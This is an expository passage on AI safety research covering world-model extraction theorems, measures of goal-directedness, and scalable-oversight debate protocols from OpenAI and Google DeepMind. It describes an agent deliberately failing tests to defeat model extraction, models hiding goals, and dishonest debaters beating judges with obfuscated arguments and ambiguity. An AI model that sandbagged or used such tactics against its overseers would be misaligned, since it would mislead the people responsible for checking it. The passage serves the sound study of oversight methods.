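
Such a system would need more than correlations. Lower infection rates among people who take a drug could mean that the drug works, or that doctors give it to healthier people. If the training data can't distinguish between these explanations, no training method can produce a system that adapts reliably to both kinds of ward.

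### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal instead of the environment. Its theorem covers the sequential decisions that the 2024 theorem leaves out.

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't randomise its choices. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times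 the best possible chance.

Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ such that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

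The warehouse robot from the first section can illustrate the proof, with one change. When it carries boxes with a charged battery, let the battery run low with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number asks the robot to carry with a charged battery ten times, recharging whenever it needs to, and offers it two ways to succeed:

- Its first action is to carry, and the battery then runs low at most k times in the ten trials.
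- Its first action is to recharge, and the battery then runs low more than k times.

The first action is only a signal and doesn't count as a trial. Because the robot can't change the odds, its signal shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Recharge |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Recharge |
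| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Carry |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Carry |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This estimate is coarse because there are only ten trials, and a true probability of 0.27 would produce the same switch. The goal has a depth of 21 (two subgoals per trial plus the signal), and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at that depth. A robot with δ = 0.2 would still have to switch at k = 3. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.2 to 0.4.

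In general, for N trials with switching point k*, the probability of at most k* low batteries and the probability of at least k* must each be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the average, so k* must be close to Np. Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, the error bound for an optimal agent with goals of depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the accident's probability. Such an agent could treat the accident as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, although a safety engineer might care about that probability more than any other.

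A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its behavior may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. The agents already planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour,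 but not that an agent trained without one would develop it.

The 2024 theorem assumes more about the agent and shows that it has a fuller model. An agent that knows how likely smoke and an alarm are to appear together after each action can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge if somebody disconnected the alarm.

### Models that nobody can read

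Many proposals for safe AI need a good model of the agent and its environment, either to check plans or to define harm and deception. Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem guarantees such a model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent, and that the model improves as the agent gets better at long tasks. This would be a good answer to the complaint that designers don't have causal models, if anyone could extract one from a real system.

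The theorem means that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table listing a good action for every history and goal would also contain a world model in this sense, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside.

Extracting the model requires a list of the environment's states and an agent that accepts precisely stated goals about them. Even the toy environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to check, and an environment described by 50 yes-or-no features has more than 10¹⁵ states. The 2024 method requires interventions on every relevant variable, including ones the agent can't observe. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

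The method also depends on the agent's cooperation. An agent that recognised the questions as a test could choose badly on purpose, which would break the assumption about its success rate, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Developers would probably want an independent world model most when they suspected this kind of deception.

An extracted model also doesn't reveal the agent's goals. A helpful agent and a harmful one could yield the same transition probabilities if they are equally competent in the same environment. The theorem recovers facts about the environment, which developers may already know, but not necessarily the agent's beliefs. Under the different assumption that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. This version is probably more useful for safety because it could show where the agent is mistaken.

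Knowing that a world model exists still has some value. An agent's internal activity determines its policy, so a model encoded in the policy must also be encoded in that activity. If researchers looked inside an agent that met the assumptions and found no model, they should suspect their search method. Small examples suggest that such searches can succeed. Richens and Everitt cite Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the language model's predictions changed to match.

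The theorem also implies that no agent can be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks in an environment if nobody can feasibly learn how that environment works.

Real systems probably don't meet the assumptions exactly. Language model agents see only part of their environment, often choose at random among likely outputs, and can succeed at one long task while failing completely at a similar one. Real environments also change over time and contain accidents that no action can undo. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns robust decisions under uncertainty. These extensions make the claim that agents contain world models more relevant to real systems, but showing that the models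 exist was not the main obstacle to using the result for safety.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A separate line of work tries to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt, starts from a utility function that an observer suspects the system is pursuing. For each achievable level of expected utility, the observer finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. These *maximum entropy* policies represent agents with the same goal and different levels of competence. The system counts as goal-directed to the extent that the best-fitting of these policies predicts its behaviour.

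Suppose a mouse can see some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and there is no ice. Each maximum entropy policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability r. The score is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting policy assigns to the mouse's choices, plus 1 so that choosing at random scores zero.

| Mouse's behaviour | Best-fitting r | Score |
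|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Always goes right | 0.5 | 0 |

The third mouse is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict what it does. It would score 1 if the observer assumed that it liked being on the right. The score therefore depends on which goal the observer assumes, a worry summed up by the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The measure also seems unable to distinguish a real agent from a system that is optimal by accident, because it is based only on what the system does. Kenton and colleagues made this objection to an earlier definition.

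Everitt then led tests of language models, reported in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). The tests use a different definition of goal-directedness, which compares how well a model does at a task with how well its abilities should allow it to do. For example, a model that can look up facts and do arithmetic, but guesses when a task needs both, is not fully goal-directed. A model that fails the task because it can't do arithmetic could still be. On four main tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

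These results are not very reassuring about hidden goals. The tests measure effort towards a goal the researchers assigned, and a model might make little effort because it has another aim. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

Separating ability from effort remains difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may show only that a task is too hard. The study therefore combined behavioural tests with probes that look for information about the goal in a model's internal activity. The agent studied coped well with task changes that didn't add difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

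### Safety theory and capability theory

DeepMind paid for most of this work through salaries. *Discovering Agents* has six authors, four of whom worked there. Of the other two, Sebastian Farquhar listed Oxford as his affiliation but had started on the project at DeepMind, and MacDermott was at Imperial College London. Everyone who wrote the two world-model papers was at Google DeepMind. The 2024 paper acknowledges discussions with colleagues but lists no outside funder.

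*Discovering Agents* presents its definition as a tool for safety analysis. The later papers start from the question of what general intelligence requires. Richens and colleagues discuss the consequences for building agents before they discuss safety. They argue that training agents without an explicit world model doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one, and that this strengthens the case for building explicit models into agents.

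This relevance to capable agents may have made the research easier to justify inside a company that builds them, but no available record shows that it did. The papers don't explain how the projects won approval, and Rohin Shah's account of how his safety team chooses projects doesn't mention usefulness for capabilities. The emphasis on general intelligence may also have been meant for the machine learning conference that published the 2025 paper.

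Developers of more capable agents can use the argument. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that broadly capable agents must have learned world models, and gives this as a reason to work on such models. The paper describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which AI agents operate, in order to make those agents more capable.

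## Debate and complexity theory at OpenAI

People training an AI system may have to reward answers they cannot check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having a second system look for mistakes in the first one's answer, with a person judging the argument between them. This method, called debate, is a form of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly.

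### The debate game

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system only for winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, since the systems should have learned to open with an answer they could defend.

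Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, Alice has no answer, and Bob wins. Alice would also have lost if she had switched to Hawaii, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska. A debater who cannot defend a disputed point loses, so the debate follows a single line through a potentially enormous tree of arguments and replies, without listing all the merits of each place.

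The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar loses to a perfect opponent and the best strategy is honesty. A system trained against copies of itself might then learn to be honest, much as game-playing systems have learned to play well. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether the hypothesis holds for a given kind of question.

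### From NP to PSPACE

In the mathematical version of the game, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. With direct judging, the algorithm checks a single system's answer and can settle only problems in NP.

An opponent makes harder questions possible. In this small formula, each number must be 1, 2 or 3:

∃x ∀y ∃z: x + y + z = 6

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge adds them up. If Alice opens with 2 and Bob picks 3, Alice picks 1 and wins because the total is 6. She could also have reached 6 if Bob had picked 1 or 2. Opening with 1 would have been a mistake, because Bob could reply with 1 and she would need a 4. If the target were 4 instead of 6, the formula would be false, and Bob could always win by choosing 3.

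Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the formula is true. The judge of a debate reads only one line of play, while a full written proof would need three here and about 7 × 10²³ if Bob had 50 turns.

By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a quantified Boolean formula. To prove that debate can solve all of these problems, Irving and colleagues only had to make the judge check the formula's final condition.

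Another game they describe makes it easiest to see why the textbook theorem holds. An algorithm might use little memory but run for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. Alice states its result and what its memory contained halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the run she describes must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the memory at the midpoint of that half, and the two repeat the process. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. An algorithm with s bits of memory has only 2ˢ possible memory states and can never finish if it repeats one, so about s rounds are always enough.

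The same halving works for counting. Suppose Alice claims there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. She has to say how many of her 9 are in the numbers up to 10 and how many are in the rest. If she says 5 and 4, Bob disputes the 5, since the true number is 4. She then claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the 2. Soon she has to claim that a particular number, such as 9, is prime, and the judge only has to check that number.

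With a polynomial-time judge, debate in this form cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. This is because a machine can work out who would win by trying every line of play in turn, with only enough memory for one debate at a time.

### What the analogy assumes about people

The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The result carries over to people only if a person can settle the last, narrow disagreement correctly and decide the whole debate on that basis. In ordinary competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

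Irving and colleagues gave several reasons why people might fail at this. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also have to judge claims about concepts they have never encountered. In one example, the debaters argue about a proof thousands of pages long until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what the terms mean. Some conclusions also depend on many weak pieces of evidence. Debate can handle these if the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but it is unclear whether it can in general.

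"AI Safety via Debate" argued that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can settle. Nobody knew whether people were above that level. The paper suggested taking majority votes among judges, giving more weight to good ones, and teaching people to judge better. It also allowed debaters to admit ignorance, provided they could defend the admission against an opponent who claimed to know the answer.

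Honest play might also be unstable during training, even if the debaters learned it. Once both were honest, they could lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them could then start lying successfully.

### Debating a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment used no language, because the language models of 2018 could not debate well enough. Two debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the judge did not. One debater had to name the digit truthfully and the other had to lie about it. They then took turns showing the judge one nonzero pixel at a time, up to a total of 4 or 6. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated more likely won.

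The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge during the search. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and won overall if it won any of them. Irving and colleagues also tested an easier version for the liar, in which it did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar names a digit first | Honest wins, liar does not |
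|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate made the judge much more accurate, but when the judge saw 4 pixels, most of the improvement depended on requiring the liar to commit to one wrong digit. Without that rule, an honest debater who moved first won only 51% of the time. When the liar still won under the rule, the judge had often mistaken a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. The honest debater could not easily refute these lies because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and the best evidence against an 8 would often have been an empty space where an 8 has a line.

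The pixel experiment is good evidence that honesty can have an advantage when nobody can fake the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning. The honest debater knew the right answer and could search for the pixels most likely to convince the judge, so the experiment did not test what happens when an honest debater knows that a claim is false but cannot find the mistake.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult. If Alice said a spot was the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass, but then he had to explain why the area around it wasn't green.

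### Trials with physics problems

OpenAI then spent more than a year testing debate with people in place of AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the work of the company's "Reflection-Humans" team in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Many of the problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

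The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They had first planned to compare judges' accuracy statistically with simpler methods, using low-paid online workers. They dropped this plan partly because debates were still unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A small average improvement would also have been little evidence of the systematic advantage for honesty that the theory predicts.

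In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and changed the subject. The team therefore made both sides list a few claims and focus each new round on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't cause a spill, and the ice and air together don't displace more. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which half of the argument was challenged.

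The team's solution was *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been argued since, so it can't tailor its answer. AI systems are easy to copy but people aren't, so for human debaters the team used a rule that rewound the debate when a debater's answer surprised the other side. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues also found it promising in practice, though they did not report that debates had reached the 90% target.

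### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported another problem in *Debate update*, and this one had no such solution. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest recipe comes from formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, for instance that the 10³⁰th binary digit of π is 0. She then asserts two things, "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but Bob would have to know the digit to say which. (In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.)

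Alice can split each assertion again. To defend any claim X, she picks another unsettled statement B and asserts "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". Both assertions are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. If her original claim is false, then after ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to be the false one.

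The debate now has to narrow to one assertion. If Bob knew where the error was, he could choose the right half ten times and win. He doesn't know, so he has to guess each time, and his chance of winning is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

| Steps in the argument, one of them false | Rounds of halving | Chance that guessing finds the error | Random steps to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 15 |
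| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% | 922 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.0001% | 943,719 |

Each extra round of splitting halves Bob's chances. Checking steps at random doesn't solve this, since he would have to check most of the argument. Random checking works better when an argument has many errors. If 64 of the 1,024 steps were false, 36 random checks would find one about 90% of the time.

The judge cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, because that would mean rejecting correct arguments too. Suppose Bob makes an honest argument of 1,024 correct steps, and Alice says that it contains an error but she doesn't know where. To the judge, this looks almost the same as when Alice makes a flawed argument and Bob can't find the error, since a randomly chosen step in her argument is correct 99.9% of the time. A judge who instead trusts arguments that nobody can fault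 will usually accept Alice's flawed one.

Barnes and Christiano's practical recipe for an obfuscated argument uses relevant subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make, because an argument about digits of π would look suspicious in a debate about ice. Each subclaim is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. As far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were not much simpler. Two that they wrote out already had around 30 claims when less than half complete, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater.

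The honest debater could respond by starting a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is misleading in this way. This could work in some cases, and Barnes and Christiano thought debate could probably handle an example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. Alice could argue that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Bob can prove that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He may still be able to convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking his proof, so his failure to find Alice's error means little.

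The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. An expert who has solved many problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy but be unable to turn that feeling into steps a layperson could check. This is a strong objection to relying on debate for knowledge that comes from experience. It is less certain how often the problem would arise outside physics, because the evidence came from a small group of people working on a few problems, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

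Later human trials often used an easier kind of question. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes trials in which half of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judge had not read, and could show the judge verified quotations from it. A debater who can quote the passage that settles a question is probably less vulnerable to an obfuscated argument than one who has to explain a physics concept such as buoyancy.

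### Why the PSPACE proof allows this

The PSPACE theorem is still correct. It shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but the debater may need unlimited computing power to find it. If Bob had such power, he could calculate the digit of π, factor RSA-2048, or check a million steps and point to the false one, so no argument could be obfuscated for him.

In the prime-counting game, when Alice claimed there were 9 primes up to 20, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range and see which of her counts was wrong. If the range went up to 2²⁰⁰, the rules and the judge's task would be the same, but Bob might know that her total was wrong without being able to count either half. He would then have to guess which count to dispute.

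Irving and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that their debaters' computing power was unrealistic, and Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The trials added evidence that people could deliberately create situations where it was too hard, in ordinary language and for question after question. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a debater with limited computing power could use its own efficient concepts to find the flaw in an exponentially large argument. They now considered this too optimistic, because a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose structure doesn't match those concepts.

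They concluded that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA is similar to NP, except that the verifier may use randomness and has a small chance of error. Debate would therefore lose most of its theoretical advantage over direct judging. It could still help a person check an argument too long to read alone, but only if the debaters had enough computing power to search the whole argument for errors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that even writing the argument down may be infeasible, because a short computation by an AI system can become far too long when broken into steps simple enough for a person to judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind later designed protocols to recover some of the lost advantage.

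### Support at OpenAI and the authors' later careers

OpenAI paid for this work mainly through salaries. Christiano had trained in the theory behind it and held a doctorate in theoretical computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. As a student he also wrote a paper on quantum money with Scott Aaronson, whom OpenAI recruited in 2022. Amodei led safety research at OpenAI and later became its vice-president of research, so his name on the paper is evidence that someone with influence over the company's research supported the idea. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand *amplification*, a method in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for an AI system.

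The company's later spending is better evidence of support. OpenAI announced the paper on its website, where Irving and colleagues also released the image game. It then paid staff and contractors to run the human trials. Irving led the Reflection team, according to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*. Elizabeth Barnes, a main researcher on the trials, had come from DeepMind. She had been Shane Legg's research assistant there, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021). She had also co-authored DeepMind's first paper on causal influence diagrams.

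The debate paper's three authors had all left OpenAI by the end of 2021. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, and debate became a research topic there too. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debate between AI systems with a human judge as the main approach in an agenda written up with an Anthropic researcher, and cites the 2018 paper as one of its sources.

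Irving later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. By 2026 he had co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI, joining its nonprofit board and the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to think people could soon lose control of AI. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 15% over the next three years.

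## Efficient debate protocols at Google DeepMind

In the 2018 theory of debate, an honest debater can always win, but finding the winning moves may take an exponential amount of work. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind have looked for rules that let the honest debater win with a feasible amount of work. The first rules they found require one debater to write out the whole argument. Later rules drop that requirement but work only for arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

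### Human judgement as an oracle

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required the honest debater to use only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work is manageable and the judge's is far smaller.

The protocols represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers a question, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw, in one step without revealing how. The debaters argue about the outcome of a written procedure that consults the oracle at some of its steps. A debater consults the oracle by predicting, from its training, what a person would answer. When the judge consults it, developers have to ask a real person, so the judge's questions are what make supervision expensive.

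The oracle is also why the protocol uses two debaters. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. The proof turns the computation into algebra, which requires its full code, and nobody has the code for a person's judgement. The theorem can fail when the computation includes an oracle. The debate result still holds, because the judge only needs the oracle's answer at the disputed step.

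### Checking one step in 3,000

For example, a contract might have 1,000 clauses, all of which must be acceptable to a lawyer. A simple procedure copies each clause, queries the oracle on whether a lawyer would accept it, and updates a count of rejected clauses. At three steps per clause, this takes 3,000 steps, 1,000 of them oracle calls. The contract passes if the final count is zero.

In the simplest version of the debate, Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step, assuming the earlier results it depends on are correct.

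Suppose clause 612 is unacceptable but Alice records it as fine. Bob runs the same procedure, sees the discrepancy at step 1,835 and names that step. A lawyer reads only that clause, and Bob wins. If Alice instead judges every clause correctly but miscounts, Bob points to the faulty addition, which the judge can check without a lawyer. If Alice makes no mistakes, any step Bob names passes and Alice wins.

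| | Steps | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3,000 | 1,000 predictions |
| Bob | 3,000 | 1,000 predictions |
| Judge | 1 | At most 1 human judgement |
| Checking without a debate | 3,000 | 1,000 human judgements |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a procedure of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The judge needs a constant number of oracle calls and time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The judge's bounds stay the same if Alice also proposes the solution, for instance by drafting the contract herself.

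In this version, the judge reads only selected parts of what Alice wrote, which the researchers treat as a form of cross-examination. Without cross-examination, the debaters can play the halving game from 2018, which takes 12 rounds for 3,000 steps and requires the judge to read a full record of the computer's memory in every round. The honest debater's work stays manageable in both versions because the whole procedure has only T steps.

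These rules prevent obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw, because Bob can check everything Alice has written. But the argument must be short enough to write out in full, in steps that a person could judge. The 2023 protocols stay within the complexity class MA, the limit Barnes and Christiano had found in 2020. They reduce the human's share of the work but do not expand the set of questions that debate can settle.

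### When people disagree

Because two lawyers may disagree about a clause, the 2023 paper has a second setting in which the oracle is random and answers yes with some probability. This lets a dishonest debater spread a lie across many small errors. For example, if all 1,000 clauses of a contract are certain to pass but Alice understates each probability by 0.001, the calculated chance that every clause passes falls from 100% to 37%.

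Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every oracle probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × ε. For the contract, K is about 1,000. If the procedure checked only whether most clauses were acceptable, and each had a 90% chance of passing, K would be between 2 and 3, because the probabilities would have to fall by about 0.4 before the majority was in doubt.

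At each step, Alice states the probability of a yes. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines whether the step counts as a yes. This result is random if either debater chose at random, so neither can rig it. The debate then moves to the next step. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability, and the judge then samples human opinion on that step.

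The example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, since these constants were chosen to make a proof work. The K² growth is a more basic problem, because debate saves human effort only if K is small compared with √T, which is not true of the contract.

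They also wrote a computer-checked version of this theorem in the proof language Lean, mainly to learn the language.

### Prover-estimator debate

Requiring Alice to write out everything gives up the original game's most attractive feature, the debaters' ability to focus on one disputed point in an enormous argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) restore this feature in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They first released the paper in 2025 and published a correction in July 2026.

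Under the older rules, Bob has to pick out the false part of Alice's argument. Here he only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. The 2025 version of the game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
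3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
5. The rules draw a true-or-false answer for each subclaim, using Bob's probabilities, and work out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice's bet pays off if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
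7. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates and settles the bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small opening reward that depends on how well her answer fits Bob's first estimate. The stakes rise steeply each round, so if Bob lies at first and Alice catches him later, she more than recovers her losses.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess which one, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can say that the main claim is false, that one subclaim must be false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true.

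Suppose Alice picks a subclaim, bets that 90% is too low, and a person then judges it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9, so she gains nothing on average. The opposite bet also averages zero. Alice can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and shows that Bob can keep up with her using only somewhat more computation. Whenever Alice can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, her method of doing so indicates how to correct them, and after a limited number of corrections she can no longer gain much. The construction uses the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

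### Stable arguments

Bob can use the same defence against some true claims. Suppose all 1,000 clauses of the contract are acceptable. Bob says the contract fails and gives each clause a 99.9% chance of being acceptable. Alice knows he is wrong, but his estimate for any clause she picks is off by only 0.001, and that is all she can win.

An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly affect the main claim. An argument that needs many steps to all be correct is not stable. Long mathematical proofs usually have this form, and so does a proof that a number is prime by showing that no range of smaller numbers contains a factor.

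Only honest provers need the stability assumption. If an argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still cannot expect to win, but an honest Alice may lose too. The honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should push her to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when the judge is human, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on a long series of imprecise judgements all being right. This reasoning is persuasive for a literature review but less so for software or mathematics, where a correct argument is often fragile and the person supervising the AI may not have a more stable one available.

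The correction also changed the definition of stability. The 2025 version used the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The difference matters because errors can be linked, so several subclaims may each be unlikely to be false, but if one is false, they all are. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

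### Picking a subclaim at random

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler game for the same kinds of problem. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that.

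Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim about society if most of 99 published papers soundly support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If Alice had listed exactly 50 papers, a single error could be enough to remove the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only 2%.

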